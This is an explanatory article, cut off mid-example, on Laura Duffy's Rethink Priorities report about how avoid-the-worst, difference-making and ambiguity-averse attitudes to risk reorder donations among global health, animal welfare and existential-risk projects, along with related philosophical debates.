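# Laura Duffy on how forms of risk aversion reorder cause priorities

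## What the report compares, and the ranking without risk aversion

In October 2023 Laura Duffy, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, published *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* Cause prioritization means deciding which broad problems should get a donor's next dollar. Duffy compared projects in three areas: global health, animal welfare, and existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of the value of its future. People usually rank such projects by expected value. Duffy worked out how the ranking changes for donors who dislike risk, and found that the change depends a good deal on which kind of risk they dislike.

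Duffy starts with a choice between two options. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expected value (EV) of an option is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, so A is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and B is worth 0.01 × 1,200 = 12. A risk-neutral donor picks the option with the highest expected value, which is B.

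Many people would hesitate to choose B, and Duffy varies the example to separate their reasons. One reason is that B will almost certainly save nobody, while 10 people die whom A would very probably have saved. Even fewer people would take a one-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives, though its expected value is also 12. This reluctance is difference-making risk aversion, which gives extra weight to cases where one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.

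If B saved 900 people instead of 1,200, its expected value would fall to 9, below A's. Some donors would still choose it, because they most want to prevent the 900 deaths and B offers a small chance of doing so. Duffy calls this "avoiding the worst". This form of risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst possible states of the world, whoever caused them. It can lead a donor to choose an option with a small chance of success, whereas difference-making risk aversion counts against such options.

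Finally, option C has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of killing 1,800. At face value, C is worth 36 − 18 = 18 lives, more than A or B. But a donor who has little faith in either percentage might treat C with extra caution. Ambiguity aversion is this extra caution when probabilities are unknown or very uncertain.

These forms of risk aversion differ from the one in finance textbooks, where an investor avoids gambles because a second million dollars is worth less to them than the first. In Duffy's examples, outcomes are already measured in units of value, and the thousandth life saved counts as much as the first. A risk-averse donor is therefore no longer maximizing expected value, which is more contentious than the investor's caution.

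The report belongs to the CURVE sequence, named after Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*. The sequence's aims were to consider alternatives to expected-value maximization for choosing between causes, and to test the claim that anyone who does maximize expected value must put existential risk ahead of everything else. Earlier work in the sequence had compared helping insects with helping chickens and humans, and found that one kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for helping insects while two other kinds weaken it. Duffy extended the comparison to more causes and tried to replace stylized numbers with empirical ones.

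### The nine options

Two options come from global health. One is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Duffy is fairly confident that money given to it does good. The other is an organization that lobbies for road-safety laws, such as drink-driving or helmet laws, in developing countries, and has about a 24% chance of success.

Three options concern farmed animals. Cage-free campaigns press companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. A shrimp-stunning project promotes machines that make slaughter more humane. The third is a hypothetical project to reduce unhealthy ammonia levels in the water where farmed shrimp live. Duffy included it to get a fuller range of what shrimp work might achieve. She did not know what it would cost, how likely it was to succeed or how many shrimp it could reach, so she assumed figures similar to those for stunning.

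The remaining four are profiles of hypothetical existential-risk projects. Compared with the conservative profile, the risky profile is less likely to affect the risk at all, and any effect it has is less likely to be good, but its expected effect is larger. Anyone who wants to apply the results to a real project, such as one in AI safety or biosecurity, has to judge first how likely that project is to work and how likely it is to backfire.

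Duffy runs each profile with two assumptions about "counterfactual credit", which is roughly how long the good effect lasts. The near-term versions use 100 to 1,000 years of credit, and the long-term versions use 10,000 to 100,000, each with 90% confidence. ("Near-term" describes how long the benefit lasts, not how soon the danger arrives.) Under difference-making aversion, the credit lasts until some unrelated event undoes the donor's achievement, such as a later disaster that destroys the civilization an earlier project saved. Under avoid-the-worst and ambiguity aversion, it lasts as long as the project still affects the probability of catastrophe.

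### Putting hens, shrimp and people on one scale

The report compares causes in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Duffy converts animal suffering into human-equivalent DALYs using the probability that each species is sentient and its welfare range, which is the span between its worst and best possible experiences relative to a human's.

Duffy puts the probability that hens are sentient between 75% and 95%, with a mean of about 90%. If hens are sentient, their welfare range is between 0.02 and 1 with 90% confidence, with a mean of 0.29. The probability that shrimp are sentient has a mean of 40% and a 90% interval from 20% to 70%. If shrimp are sentient, their welfare range is between 0.01 and 2, with a mean of 0.44.

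Shrimp get a higher mean range than hens only because Duffy is less sure about them and so gives them a wider interval. Duffy uses lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, and the median of such a distribution is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. That is about 0.14 for both species, but the wider interval for shrimp leaves more room for very large values, up to a cap of five times the human range, and these raise the mean. Multiplying the mean probability by the mean range gives roughly 0.26 for hens and 0.18 for shrimp. A risk-neutral donor counts the upper tail in full, so a good part of the shrimp projects' expected value rests on it. Many people would find these ranges high, and Duffy also considered much lower ones.

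Duffy also corrects the hen figures by assuming that cage-free campaigns have become 20% to 60% less cost-effective than they were in 2019 estimates.

### The score and the risk-neutral ranking

Duffy reports each result as a score, the base-10 logarithm of the value that $1,000 produces. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of value, a score of 3.5 means about 3,162, and a project that scores 1 point higher than another is ten times as cost-effective. If a project is worse than doing nothing, its score is minus the logarithm of the size of the loss, so −5 means a loss of 100,000 units. Scores are best compared within a single risk model, because the units can differ between models.

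Without risk aversion, the nine options rank as follows. Duffy gives the DALY figures for shrimp ammonia, stunning and malaria; the others are converted from the rounded scores.

| Option | Score | Approximate DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | 100,000 |
| Long-term conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | 40,000 |
| Shrimp ammonia (hypothetical) | 3.2 | 1,500 |
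| Near-term risky existential-risk project | 3.2 | 1,600 |
| Cage-free hen campaigns | 3.1 | 1,300 |
| Near-term conservative existential-risk project | 2.8 | 600 |
| Shrimp stunning | 1.6 | 38 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 19 |
| Road-safety laws | 1.3 | 20 |

Existential risk's large lead at the top of the table depends almost entirely on how long the benefit is assumed to last. The long-term risky project is about eighty times as good as the hen campaigns, but the near-term risky project is only just ahead of them, and the near-term conservative project does about half as much good as they do. On these numbers, even a strict expected-value maximizer would put existential risk clearly first only by assuming effects that last for many thousands of years. Some longtermists would allow far more than 100,000 years, which would widen the lead further.

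Lower in the ranking, hen campaigns have about sixty times the expected value of bed nets. The ammonia project has about forty times the expected value of stunning, because slaughter takes up a small part of a shrimp's life, while bad water can affect much of it. Duffy calls this comparison speculative, since an ammonia project might not be feasible in the short run. Bed nets and road-safety laws are a useful pair for studying risk because they have nearly the same expected value but very different chances of achieving nothing.

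These scores come from the Effective Altruism Forum version, which Duffy revised on 6 November 2023. The revision corrected the share of shrimp that reach slaughter age but die before slaughter, which raised the stunning estimate from about 30 DALYs per $1,000 to 38. It also updated the global burden of malaria, which had no discernible effect on the results. Rethink Priorities still shows the older table on its site, with the decimals cut off. The hen campaigns score 3 there and the near-term conservative project scores 2, which suggests a tenfold gap when the real gap is about twofold.

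### What the numbers leave out

Duffy claims only that a reader who accepts these inputs and this method will get roughly this ranking. Many of the inputs are guesses or considered judgments. The model of existential risk is deliberately simple, and Duffy warns that its outputs are not her final view or Rethink Priorities'. She counts only the direct effects of each project, so the ranking leaves out any backlash or change in public attitudes that a campaign causes.

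The report also covers a single donation at a single time, with no diminishing returns. The ranking is therefore a guide to small sums, and it cannot show whether a donor should divide money between charities. This is a real gap in a report on risk aversion. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, a journal article on closely related questions, argues that risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can each be a good reason to divide money instead of giving it all to the most promising charity.

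The unit is also a problem, because DALY weights, at least since their 2010 revision, measure how healthy a person is, not how good their life feels. Pain relief may matter enormously to a dying patient but avert very few DALYs. The unit is even less suited to measuring a hen's suffering. These limitations probably have little effect on the broad ranking, since many of the gaps are tenfold or more, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

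### Two projects with the same expected value

A small example makes the effect of each attitude easier to follow. Suppose a disaster that would cost 1,000 units of value has a 10% chance of happening. Project X cuts that chance to 9%. Project Y does nothing about the disaster and adds 10 units of value for certain. X is worth 1% × 1,000 = 10 units in expectation and Y is worth 10, so a risk-neutral donor has no reason to prefer either. In terms of how the whole world turns out:

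| | If the disaster happens | If it does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1,000 (10% chance) | 0 (90%) | −100 |
| Project X | −1,000 (9%) | 0 (91%) | −90 |
| Project Y | −990 (10%) | +10 (90%) | −90 |

Those figures matter to a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes. A donor who cares about making a difference looks at the change each project causes. If X never causes a disaster, it has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 units and a 99% chance of changing nothing, while Y adds 10 units every time. The whole table is also based on a known fall from 10% to 9%. A donor averse to ambiguity will want to know where the 9% came from and whether the true figure could be 10% or 11%.

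### What Rethink Priorities did next

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities announced that it would start using other decision theories alongside its expected-value calculations. These included two that Duffy had modeled: risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, and weighted linear utility (WLU), which weights outcomes by how bad they are. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, who wrote the announcement, did not think the debate between the theories was settled. Under pure expected-value maximization, a large enough payoff can justify a bet however unlikely it is to succeed, and they thought that in strict logic this leads to spending everything on schemes such as improving the welfare of protons. The alternatives each give up some plausible axiom of rational choice, and neither REU nor WLU fully removes the problem of tiny chances of huge payoffs. Davis and Wildeford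 concluded that a donor might need to be more than 90% sure of one theory, or of a group of theories that agree in practice, before ignoring the disagreement. Their provisional approach was to look for options that do well under several theories, and they cited Duffy's findings on hen campaigns as an example.

In 2024 the organization released a Portfolio Builder, a tool that lets users choose an attitude to risk and set how quickly returns fall as a cause receives more money. The second setting addressed one of the gaps in Duffy's report.

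In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its first distribution round totaled more than $700,000. To account for different attitudes to risk, Rethink Priorities estimated each recipient fund's effects under eight risk profiles, over six time periods. It lists the CURVE sequence among the work behind the fund.

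Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the eight profiles and refers readers to Duffy's report for details. The neutral profile is plain expected value. An "upside skeptical" profile gives outcomes full weight up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. A "downside critical" profile multiplies harms by five, a combined profile does both, and several others apply WLU at different strengths. Only some of the profiles feed into current recommendations. All of them reweight the effects of a fund's own grants rather than states of the whole world, so they are closer to Duffy's difference-making models than to her avoid-the-worst model. The cut-offs are matters of judgment, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Methodology* that a different threshold would have changed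 the results.

In an example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, changing the profile redirects a donor's entire $10 million. The donor cares only about humans, including those in the far future. Under the neutral profile, all the money goes to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund with a score of 1.12 × 10³¹. Under the upside-skeptical profile, with every other input unchanged, Sentinel Bio's score drops to −5.18 × 10²⁹. All the money then goes to GiveWell, which funds global health work and whose score falls only from 20,024 to 19,796.

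## Avoiding the worst outcomes

Duffy models the wish to avoid the worst states of the world with risk-weighted expected utility (REU), Lara Buchak's rule. The rule builds up the value of an option step by step:

1. Order the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Start with the value of the worst outcome, since the donor is certain to do at least that well.
3. For each step up the order, take the improvement over the outcome below, multiply it by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well, and add the result.

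For outcomes worth u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, this gives:

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, represents the donor's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the sum is the expected value. A cautious donor has a convex r, which curves below the line r(p) = p. If r(p) = p², for example, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the worse half of the outcomes gets three times the weight of the better half. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022), Buchak thinks five times the weight is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

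The Allais paradox is part of the case for such a rule. People typically prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the first preference implies that 11% of the value of $1 million exceeds 10% of the value of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. So no expected-value maximizer can have both preferences, however they value the prizes. A convex r allows both, because raising the chance of winning at least $1 million from 99% to 100% then matters more than raising it from 10% to 11%.

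### Preventing a disaster that is unlikely, and one that is likely

Take the two projects that a risk-neutral donor could not choose between. Project X cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit disaster from 10% to 9%, and Project Y adds 10 units for certain. With r(p) = p²:

- Doing nothing is worth −1,000 + 0.90² × 1,000 = −190.
- Project X is worth −1,000 + 0.91² × 1,000 = −171.9, a gain of 18.1.
- Project Y is worth −990 + 0.90² × 1,000 = −180, a gain of 10.

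Preventing the disaster is now clearly better. But suppose the background chance of disaster is 90% and X cuts it to 89%. Doing nothing is worth −1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = −990, and X is worth −1,000 + 0.11² × 1,000 = −987.9. X gains only 2.1, while Y still gains 10. When disaster is likely either way, escaping it is a lucky outcome, and a cautious donor gives lucky outcomes less weight. With this r, X beats Y only if the background chance of disaster is below about one half.

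This is an analysis of the rule, not one of Duffy's findings. It means that a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes has no automatic reason to favor existential-risk work, and one who thinks catastrophe is very likely could have a reason to favor other work.

The same arithmetic applies to projects that might backfire. If X raised the chance of disaster from 10% to 11%, the loss would be 17.9, almost as large as the 18.1 gained by success. Both are larger than they would be for a risk-neutral donor, so equal chances of each still roughly cancel out. Under this rule alone, a small chance of backfire counts against a project in about the same proportion as it does under expected value.

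### Duffy's eight states

Duffy's version has eight states of the world, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. The scores below are for moderate risk aversion, with no extra penalty for uncertain probabilities. Duffy gives no REU score for road-safety laws.

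| Option | REU score | Value compared with the risk-neutral estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky existential-risk project | 4.3 | About a fifth |
| Long-term conservative existential-risk project | 3.9 | About a fifth |
| Cage-free hen campaigns | 3.1 | Unchanged |
| Shrimp ammonia (hypothetical) | 2.7 | About a third |
| Near-term risky existential-risk project | 2.3 | About an eighth |
| Near-term conservative existential-risk project | 1.9 | About an eighth |
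| Shrimp stunning | 1.4 | About 60% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | Unchanged |

Hen campaigns rise from fifth place to third, and everything else keeps its relative position. The gaps change more. The long-term risky project goes from about eighty times as good as hen campaigns to about sixteen times as good. The near-term risky project goes from slightly better than hen campaigns to about a sixth as good.

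### A conflict between the text and the tables

These scores seem to conflict with what the researchers say about this attitude. In a follow-up report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy says that aversion to bad states of the world makes existential-risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes. In the conference talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Duffy's colleague Clatterbuck (2024) also says that someone with this attitude will, at first sight, be even more inclined toward preventing existential risks. Yet every existential-risk project in the table falls relative to hens and malaria. In the follow-up's own table, all twelve existential-risk scenarios also drop, by 0.7 to 1.0 points, which leaves them with a fifth to a tenth of their value, while hens and malaria hold steady.

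Different units cannot explain this, because each comparison with hens is within a single column, and existential-risk work does worse in those comparisons too.

A high background risk is a possible but strained explanation. With r(p) = p², the background chance of catastrophe would have to be about 90% to cut a project's value to a fifth. That would be very pessimistic, since the follow-up covers only the next 120 to 180 years.

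The shrimp scores are also puzzling, because the ammonia project's score falls when the squared rule should raise it. If shrimp have a 40% chance of being sentient, the rule should give relieving their suffering a weight of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, up from 0.4. Rethink Priorities says that possible shrimp suffering gets disproportionate weight in this model, and Clatterbuck mentions an earlier study in which a strong wish to avoid the worst favored giving everything to shrimp. The hen and malaria scores change as expected. Hen work should gain about a tenth because hens are very probably sentient, and malaria work should not change because malaria is present in every state.

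The REU model's risk-neutral baseline, which the follow-up mentions, may give existential-risk and shrimp projects lower scores than the ordinary expected-value estimates do. Risk aversion could then raise their scores and still leave them below the ordinary estimates. But the published summaries don't include the baseline scores or explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, donors should be wary of relying on either the claimed boost or the size of the fall.

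### Value outside the model

Eight states are also very few for a rule that depends on comparing whole worlds. Duffy's states count only the burdens of malaria, catastrophe, hen suffering and shrimp suffering. They leave out everything else that makes a world good or bad, including other diseases, wild animals and most human happiness. Counting the rest could change which states are the worst, and so which projects get extra weight.

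Duffy's correction to the malaria figures affected only the REU model, because REU requires a size for each burden. The first version used 63 million DALYs a year, a figure that also covered neglected tropical diseases. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a health research center, puts malaria alone at about 46 million, with a range from 24 million to 80 million. The correction did not change the results, as would be expected if malaria adds the same burden to all eight states, since the differences between them would stay the same.

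Uncertain background value might matter much more. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Expected value and REU always rank a dominant option higher. Suppose a safe option adds 1 unit and a risky one adds 3 units or nothing, with equal chances. Taken alone, neither dominates, because the safe option is more likely to add at least 1 unit and the risky one is more likely to add 3. But suppose the value of the rest of the world is uncertain by ten units or so in either direction, with long tails. The safe option's guarantee then hardly affects how the total turns out, and the risky option can have the better chance of reaching every level.

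Large enough background uncertainty could force a risk-averse donor to agree with a risk-neutral one. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is probably large enough to require putting reducing existential risk first whenever it has the highest expected value, but says other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.

A weakness of the argument is that it requires background value to be independent of what the donor affects, while many of our doubts apply to both. For example, if moral value depends on the number of neurons, the values of hens, wild animals and future people all change at once. A simulation that included background value would be a better test than the general argument.

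### When extinction is not the worst case

In Duffy's model, the worst states are those in which the future is lost. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a future worse than extinction, in which humanity survives for a billion years with almost everyone in misery. Pettigrew measures value in years of extremely happy human life and assigns illustrative probabilities to four futures. The last two columns below show the calculation of what each future contributes to the value of the status quo.

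| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +100 trillion | +0.3 trillion |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

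A risk-neutral donor values the future at about 99 trillion happy life-years. Preventing extinction makes all the other futures proportionally more likely, so cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy life-years. For a risk-averse donor with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, the future is worth about −1.1 trillion. That donor would rank Pettigrew's fictional Quiet End Foundation, which works toward a painless end to humanity, above a charity that prevents extinction. This risk aversion is moderate. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

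Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any background probability of extinction, but it depends on other inputs. If art and science make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, an exponent of 1.5 is no longer enough to favor extinction, although 1.6 would be. The result also depends on the probability of the long miserable future, which nobody can estimate reliably. With an exponent of 1.5, the preference for extinction disappears if that probability is below about 1 in 24 million. Even with an exponent of 2, it disappears below about 1 in 100 million.

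Many people will take Pettigrew's conclusion as a reason to reject REU. Part of REU's appeal is that it makes sense of ordinary caution, but few ordinarily cautious people would end humanity to avoid a 1-in-10-million chance of misery when a wonderful future was a hundred times as likely. Defenders can answer that expected value also has odd results here. On Pettigrew's numbers, it ranks cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion above saving the lives of 100 young children.

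Pettigrew's conclusion depends partly on the shape of r. Raising a tiny probability to the power of 1.5 makes it far smaller, so the happy future loses more than 99% of its weight. The function r(p) = ½p + ½p² is also convex, and under it the birdwatcher would value the gamble at 37.5 species, so the attitude to an even chance is much the same. But the happy future keeps half its weight, and preventing extinction is easily the better choice. A donor can therefore be averse to the worst outcomes without accepting Pettigrew's conclusion, provided they do not discount small chances of very good outcomes almost entirely.

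Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude. For a donor comparing causes, the argument is most useful as a warning against assuming that extinction is the worst case. Clatterbuck gives the same warning, citing futures such as more widespread factory farming, huge numbers of mistreated digital minds and a miserable dictatorship run through AI. A donor who fears these futures may do better to work on improving the future humanity would have if it survives than on preventing extinction. In Pettigrew's model, with an exponent of 1.5, the extinction-preventing charity soon comes out ahead if both charities also spend some of their money on making a good future more likely than a bad one, given survival. Rethink Priorities lists future suffering risks as a possible extension of Duffy's model.

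### Whose caution should count

Pettigrew also argues that donors who do not mind risk should choose as if they did. In Pettigrew's example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader has to decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. They all agree about the odds and about how good or bad each result would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could harm other people should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so a donor choosing on their behalf may have to be cautious.

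The argument for avoiding the worst outcomes adapts Buchak's principle that, when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Buchak applies it to decisions that mainly affect future people, such as climate policy. If the principle is sound, anyone who funds existential-risk work is obliged to avoid the worst outcomes, whatever their own attitude to risk.

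Mogensen argues that the principle does not support Pettigrew's conclusion. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so a donor who applies r to total welfare will flip the coin. But if both people have r(p) = p², each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Pettigrew's method applies a shared attitude to the total, so it imposes a gamble that neither person wants. Pettigrew replies that any plausible decision theory would do this if the aim is the greatest total, since the total is higher however the coin lands. Mogensen answers that, in that case, respect for people's attitudes to risk cannot be the reason for using the method.

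The alternative is to calculate each person's own risk-weighted welfare and add up the results. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in a future where they never exist, so the calculation cannot be done for most of the people whom existential-risk work affects. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids this problem but makes the principle largely irrelevant to the far future.

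Mogensen also considers working out the sum for each possible population and then applying the rule again across populations. In one example, adding a person with a life worth living to one state, and changing nothing else, lowers a prospect's value under this method from about 6.7 to 4.6. Some philosophers would avoid these problems by giving nonexistence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen does not find this credible.

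If Mogensen is right, a risk-neutral donor need not become cautious out of concern for future people's attitudes. The objection does not affect Pettigrew's other argument, which is about donors who are themselves averse to the worst outcomes.

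## Wanting one's own action to make a difference

Some donors worry less about how bad the world might be than about whether their own money achieved anything. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck imagines a major philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from programs against child malnutrition to improving conditions at insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects are sentient, but so many insects would benefit that the move has the higher expected value. Many people would still object that she has almost certainly wasted the money.

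A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes would side with Jane, because in the worst case, enormous numbers of insects are suffering. But an aversion to futility is a reason against helping the insects, even for a donor who doesn't think their pain matters less than human pain. Duffy models this aversion with two rules, DMREU and WLU.

### Ranking the changes an action causes

Duffy and Clatterbuck developed difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU). It applies Buchak's rule to the change an action makes to the value of each state of the world, compared with doing nothing, rather than to the value itself. Doing nothing therefore always scores zero.

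Project X cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit disaster by one percentage point. If we apply r(p) = p² to the difference the action makes, X is worth 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1, while Project Y's certain 10 units are still worth 10. When we applied the same r to states of the whole world, X gained 18.1 and beat Y.

This calculation gives X credit only if it averts a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Duffy applies the same test to existential-risk projects under both rules. A donor who valued the drop in probability itself would credit X with 10 units for certain.

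A chance of backfiring counts against an action far more under this rule than under the avoid-the-worst rule. Suppose X also has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster that would not have happened. Its expected value is still 5 units, but its DMREU is −1,000 + 0.995² × 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000, or about −9.9. This is because the rule gives the chance of harm almost double its usual weight and the chance of success almost none. If X could fail but never backfire, its DMREU could not be negative.

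The rule also gives donors a reason to split their money. Suppose each of two charities has an independent 50% chance of turning a donation into 100 units of good, and half a donation does half as much. Giving everything to one charity and splitting the money both have an expected value of 50. Under the rule, however, giving everything to one charity is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25. Splitting gives a 75% chance of at least 50 units and a 25% chance of 100, so it is worth 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25.

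### How cautious a "moderate" donor is

Duffy labels her moderate level of DMREU "0.05". A donor at this level would need at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor would need 1%, and a donor with r(p) = p² would need 10%.

Duffy chose the level by intuition and with the help of a Twitter poll. Only about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%, so "moderate" is relatively cautious even among people who dislike risk.

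If r were a power function, the threshold would imply an exponent of about 1.54, since 0.05 to that power is 0.01. Duffy's code may use a different function. With this exponent, a 99% chance of saving 10 people in Duffy's opening choice would be worth about 9.8 lives, and a 1% chance of saving 1,200 would be worth about 1.0.

However, a single poll question about a 5% chance can't settle how to weight much smaller chances. With an exponent of 1.54, a one-in-a-million chance of success keeps only about 1/1,700 of its ordinary weight. The function r(p) = 0.1p + 0.9p^1.73 implies nearly the same answer to the poll question, but lets that chance keep a tenth of its weight. The choice between these functions matters a great deal for a long-shot project that rarely backfires.

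The question also doesn't show whether people are averse to risk in how the world turns out or in the difference they make themselves. If everything else about the world is fixed, Buchak's rule gives the same answer whether it is applied to the whole world or to the change the donor makes. The poll may therefore have measured how much caution people want without showing that they want it about their own impact.

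### Weighting outcomes by how bad they are

Duffy's other rule, weighted linear utility (WLU), comes from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson. It is a weighted average. For outcomes with value u and probability p:

WLU = sum of p × w(u) × u, divided by the sum of p × w(u)

The weight w(u) is larger for worse outcomes. A gamble with a 55% chance of +100 and a 45% chance of −100 has an expected value of 10. If losses have a weight of 1.5 and gains a weight of 1, the weighted sum of the outcomes is 55 − 67.5 = −12.5, and the average weight is 0.55 + 0.675 = 1.225. Dividing the sum by the average weight gives the gamble a value of about −10, so the donor turns it down.

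DMREU weights outcomes by their order, so multiplying every stake by ten multiplies the result by ten. In WLU, the weights depend on the size of the outcomes. Suppose a loss of size L has a weight of 1 + L/1,000. The gamble above is then worth about +5, but with stakes of 1,000 instead of 100 it is worth about −240. A donor using WLU might therefore accept a small gamble and refuse a larger one with the same odds.

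WLU becomes a difference-making rule only because Duffy sets the value of the rest of the world to zero. She did so because estimating the world's total value seemed intractable. But her avoid-the-worst model assigns values to eight states of the world, so she could have run WLU on those too. That would have shown how much of the WLU result comes from weighting bad outcomes and how much from looking only at the donor's own effects.

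### The scores

The table gives Duffy's results at moderate levels of each rule. The 0.10 for WLU is a coefficient on its own scale, not a probability threshold.

| Option | DMREU (0.05) | WLU (0.10) | DMREU value compared with the risk-neutral estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free hen campaigns | 2.8 | 2.6 | About half |
| Shrimp ammonia (hypothetical) | 2.1 | 2.2 | About a twelfth |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.2 | 1.1 | About four-fifths |
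| Road-safety laws | 0.87 | 0.58 | A little over a third |
| Shrimp stunning | 0.85 | 0.87 | Just under a fifth |
| Near-term conservative existential-risk project | −1.8 | −1.6 | Worse than doing nothing |
| Near-term risky existential-risk project | −3.3 | −3.3 | Worse than doing nothing |
| Long-term conservative existential-risk project | −3.8 | −3.8 | Worse than doing nothing |
| Long-term risky existential-risk project | −5.3 | −5.4 | Worse than doing nothing |

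The four existential-risk projects rank in exactly the reverse of their risk-neutral order. The long-term versions are credited with about a hundred times as many years as the near-term ones, and under DMREU their losses are about a hundred times as large. For this donor, the usual argument for existential-risk work, that the future could be vast, becomes an argument against it, because a backfire would destroy that future.

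A less cautious donor would still reject these projects unless close to risk-neutral. Duffy finds that the conservative projects remain better than doing nothing at a low level of difference-making aversion, but that a donor with a threshold of 3% instead of 5% would still reject all four under DMREU. The risky projects become worse than doing nothing at even small levels of aversion. These results depend on the chances of backfiring that Duffy assumed.

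Hen campaigns rank first under both rules and remain at least thirty times as good as bed nets. Rethink Priorities reports that their value turns negative only at the highest level of WLU tested. The campaigns do good in the vast majority of simulations, but at that level a small chance of great harm outweighs this good.

The ammonia project's value falls much further, and doubts about whether shrimp are sentient can explain only part of the fall. With the illustrative exponent of 1.54, a 40% chance of sentience would by itself leave the project with about 60% of its value, but it keeps only about 8%. The wide range for how much shrimp can suffer probably explains much of the rest, since a cautious donor heavily discounts the high end of that range.

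Within global health, the same attitude lowers the value of road-safety laws, because they will probably achieve nothing. Their expected value is nearly equal to that of bed nets, but they are worth about half as much as bed nets under DMREU and less than a third as much under WLU.

### Credit for a catastrophe that never happened

An obvious objection is that nobody can know whether an action averted an existential catastrophe. A researcher's paper might inspire someone else to make a breakthrough without which everyone would have died, but if everyone survives, neither of them will ever find out that the breakthrough was needed. It also seems strange to make the value of a donation depend on what happens years later, when the donor has to decide now.

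This is less damaging than it looks, because DMREU uses probabilities that a donor can estimate in advance and doesn't require anyone to check the result. Nobody can identify which people a road-safety law saved, either.

Shared achievements are harder to deal with. Suppose that averting a catastrophe takes ten projects and all ten go ahead. The effort would have failed if any one had been missing, so each project gets credit for the whole result. But if there are eleven projects and any ten are enough, no single project makes a difference, even though together they avert the catastrophe. Duffy acknowledges that the right model may lie between counting averted catastrophes and counting reductions in their probability, with some value for contributions that are necessary but not sufficient. She leaves this case to future research because it is hard to model. The omission is serious because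 much existential-risk work consists of small contributions to a joint effort.

### Why a benevolent donor might reject the attitude

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this kind of caution cannot come from pure benevolence, which they take to be a preference for whatever makes the world better. They argue that even donors who want to make a difference by DMREU's measure, rather than out of simple vanity, make bad choices once they are averse to risk. By that more sensible measure, someone who jumps into a pond ahead of a better rescuer makes a worse difference, despite being more directly involved in the rescue.

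In their main example, a fair coin determines how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

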